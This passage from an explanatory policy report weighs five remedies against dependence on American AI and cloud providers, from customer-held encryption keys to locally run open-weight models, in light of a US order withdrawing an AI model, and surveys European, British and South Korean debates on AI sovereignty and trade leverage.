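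Most European firms still rank productivity above full control of their AI or data, though concern about control is growing, researcher Francesca Musiani told Raconteur for *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. The article also cites an EU estimate that the bloc depends on foreign providers for over 80% of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property.

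### What each remedy prevents

Customers who want to depend less on a foreign provider have five main options. None protects against everything.

| Remedy | Foreign demand for stored data | Closed account | Withdrawn AI model | No new American chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data stored at home | No help | No help | No help | No help |
| Locally owned cloud | Helps, if no foreign firm controls the data | Helps | Helps only with open-weight models | No help |
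| Keys held by the customer | Protects the contents | No help | No help | No help |
| Several suppliers | No help | Helps | Helps, unless an order covers them all | No help |
| Open-weight model run locally | Keeps prompts from the provider | Helps | Helps | Existing chips keep working |

**Data stored at home.** An American parent company can close an account even if the data is stored in Britain, and the CLOUD Act's reach depends on who controls the data, not where it is. Milward's assurance to MPs that Microsoft's British data centres are "not on wheels" addresses neither risk. Local storage mainly helps if a cable breaks, or if the law requires data to stay in the country. Microsoft also offers a version of Azure that can run some work while temporarily disconnected, which would give a customer a chance to move elsewhere.

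A European cloud company with no American parent is much harder for Washington to command, though it may still come under American jurisdiction if it does enough business in the United States. Many products sold as "sovereign" still depend on American companies. The French defence company Thales is working with Google on a sovereign cloud for Germany, and Telefónica has a similar agreement with Google in Spain. If an order stopped Google from supplying updates, the installed software would probably keep running for a while, but it would gradually become less secure.

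If only the customer holds the encryption keys, a provider that receives a CLOUD Act demand can hand over only scrambled data. This is the best protection for stored files. It would not have helped Nayara, which needed access to its account, and it does little for a hosted AI model because the provider needs readable prompts.

Having a second supplier helps when one company withdraws its service, as the reported plans of the Israeli unit suggest. It works less well against a government. A firm in Lyon that uses Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still depends on one foreign state, because all three companies answer to the United States. The June 2026 order covered two models, so customers could switch to an older Claude model or to a competitor's. A wider order could have blocked those too.

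**Open-weight models run locally.** Once a company has downloaded the weights, nobody abroad can withdraw them. But the company still depends on the developer to release new versions. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, warns against counting on commercial developers to keep publishing their models. Many of the strongest open-weight models are also Chinese, so a European user may be swapping one foreign source of updates for another.

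The other drawback is lower quality. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The gap changes with each release and may be wider for some tasks.

Fable 5 was unavailable for about nineteen days. A company that gave up closed models to avoid such an outage would always be about three months behind, which looks like a bad trade for most businesses. Keeping an open-weight model tested and ready as a backup makes more sense. The company then pays for spare chips and testing, and accepts lower quality only during a cut-off. An army or an intelligence service might reasonably choose to run its own model permanently, because even a short outage could be disastrous.

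### American chips and counter-leverage

All five remedies leave the customer dependent on American chips, or on chips made with American technology. Servers already running should keep working, but their owners will eventually have to replace them. The American rule on rented compute also already limits whom some foreign data centres may serve.

European researchers disagree about whether Europe should try to end this dependence by building its own AI. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wants joint investment on the model of Airbus, covering chip design as well as AI models. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen points out that Europe lacks the data centres and the electricity. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe can match models like Mythos 5. He would instead secure access through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade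 threats. The threats matter most because a contract with Anthropic would not have stopped the Commerce Department from sending its letter.

Britain and South Korea have considered similar ideas. Before the Fable 5 order, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall argued that Britain should specialise in a few things so crucial that others could never cut it out (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*). After the order, some in South Korea called for the country to develop its own model and use its position in the chip supply chain as leverage (Nam, 2026, *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*). South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips need, so a threat to withhold it would be serious. But to carry out that threat, the government would have to stop Samsung and SK Hynix from selling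 to some of their biggest customers.
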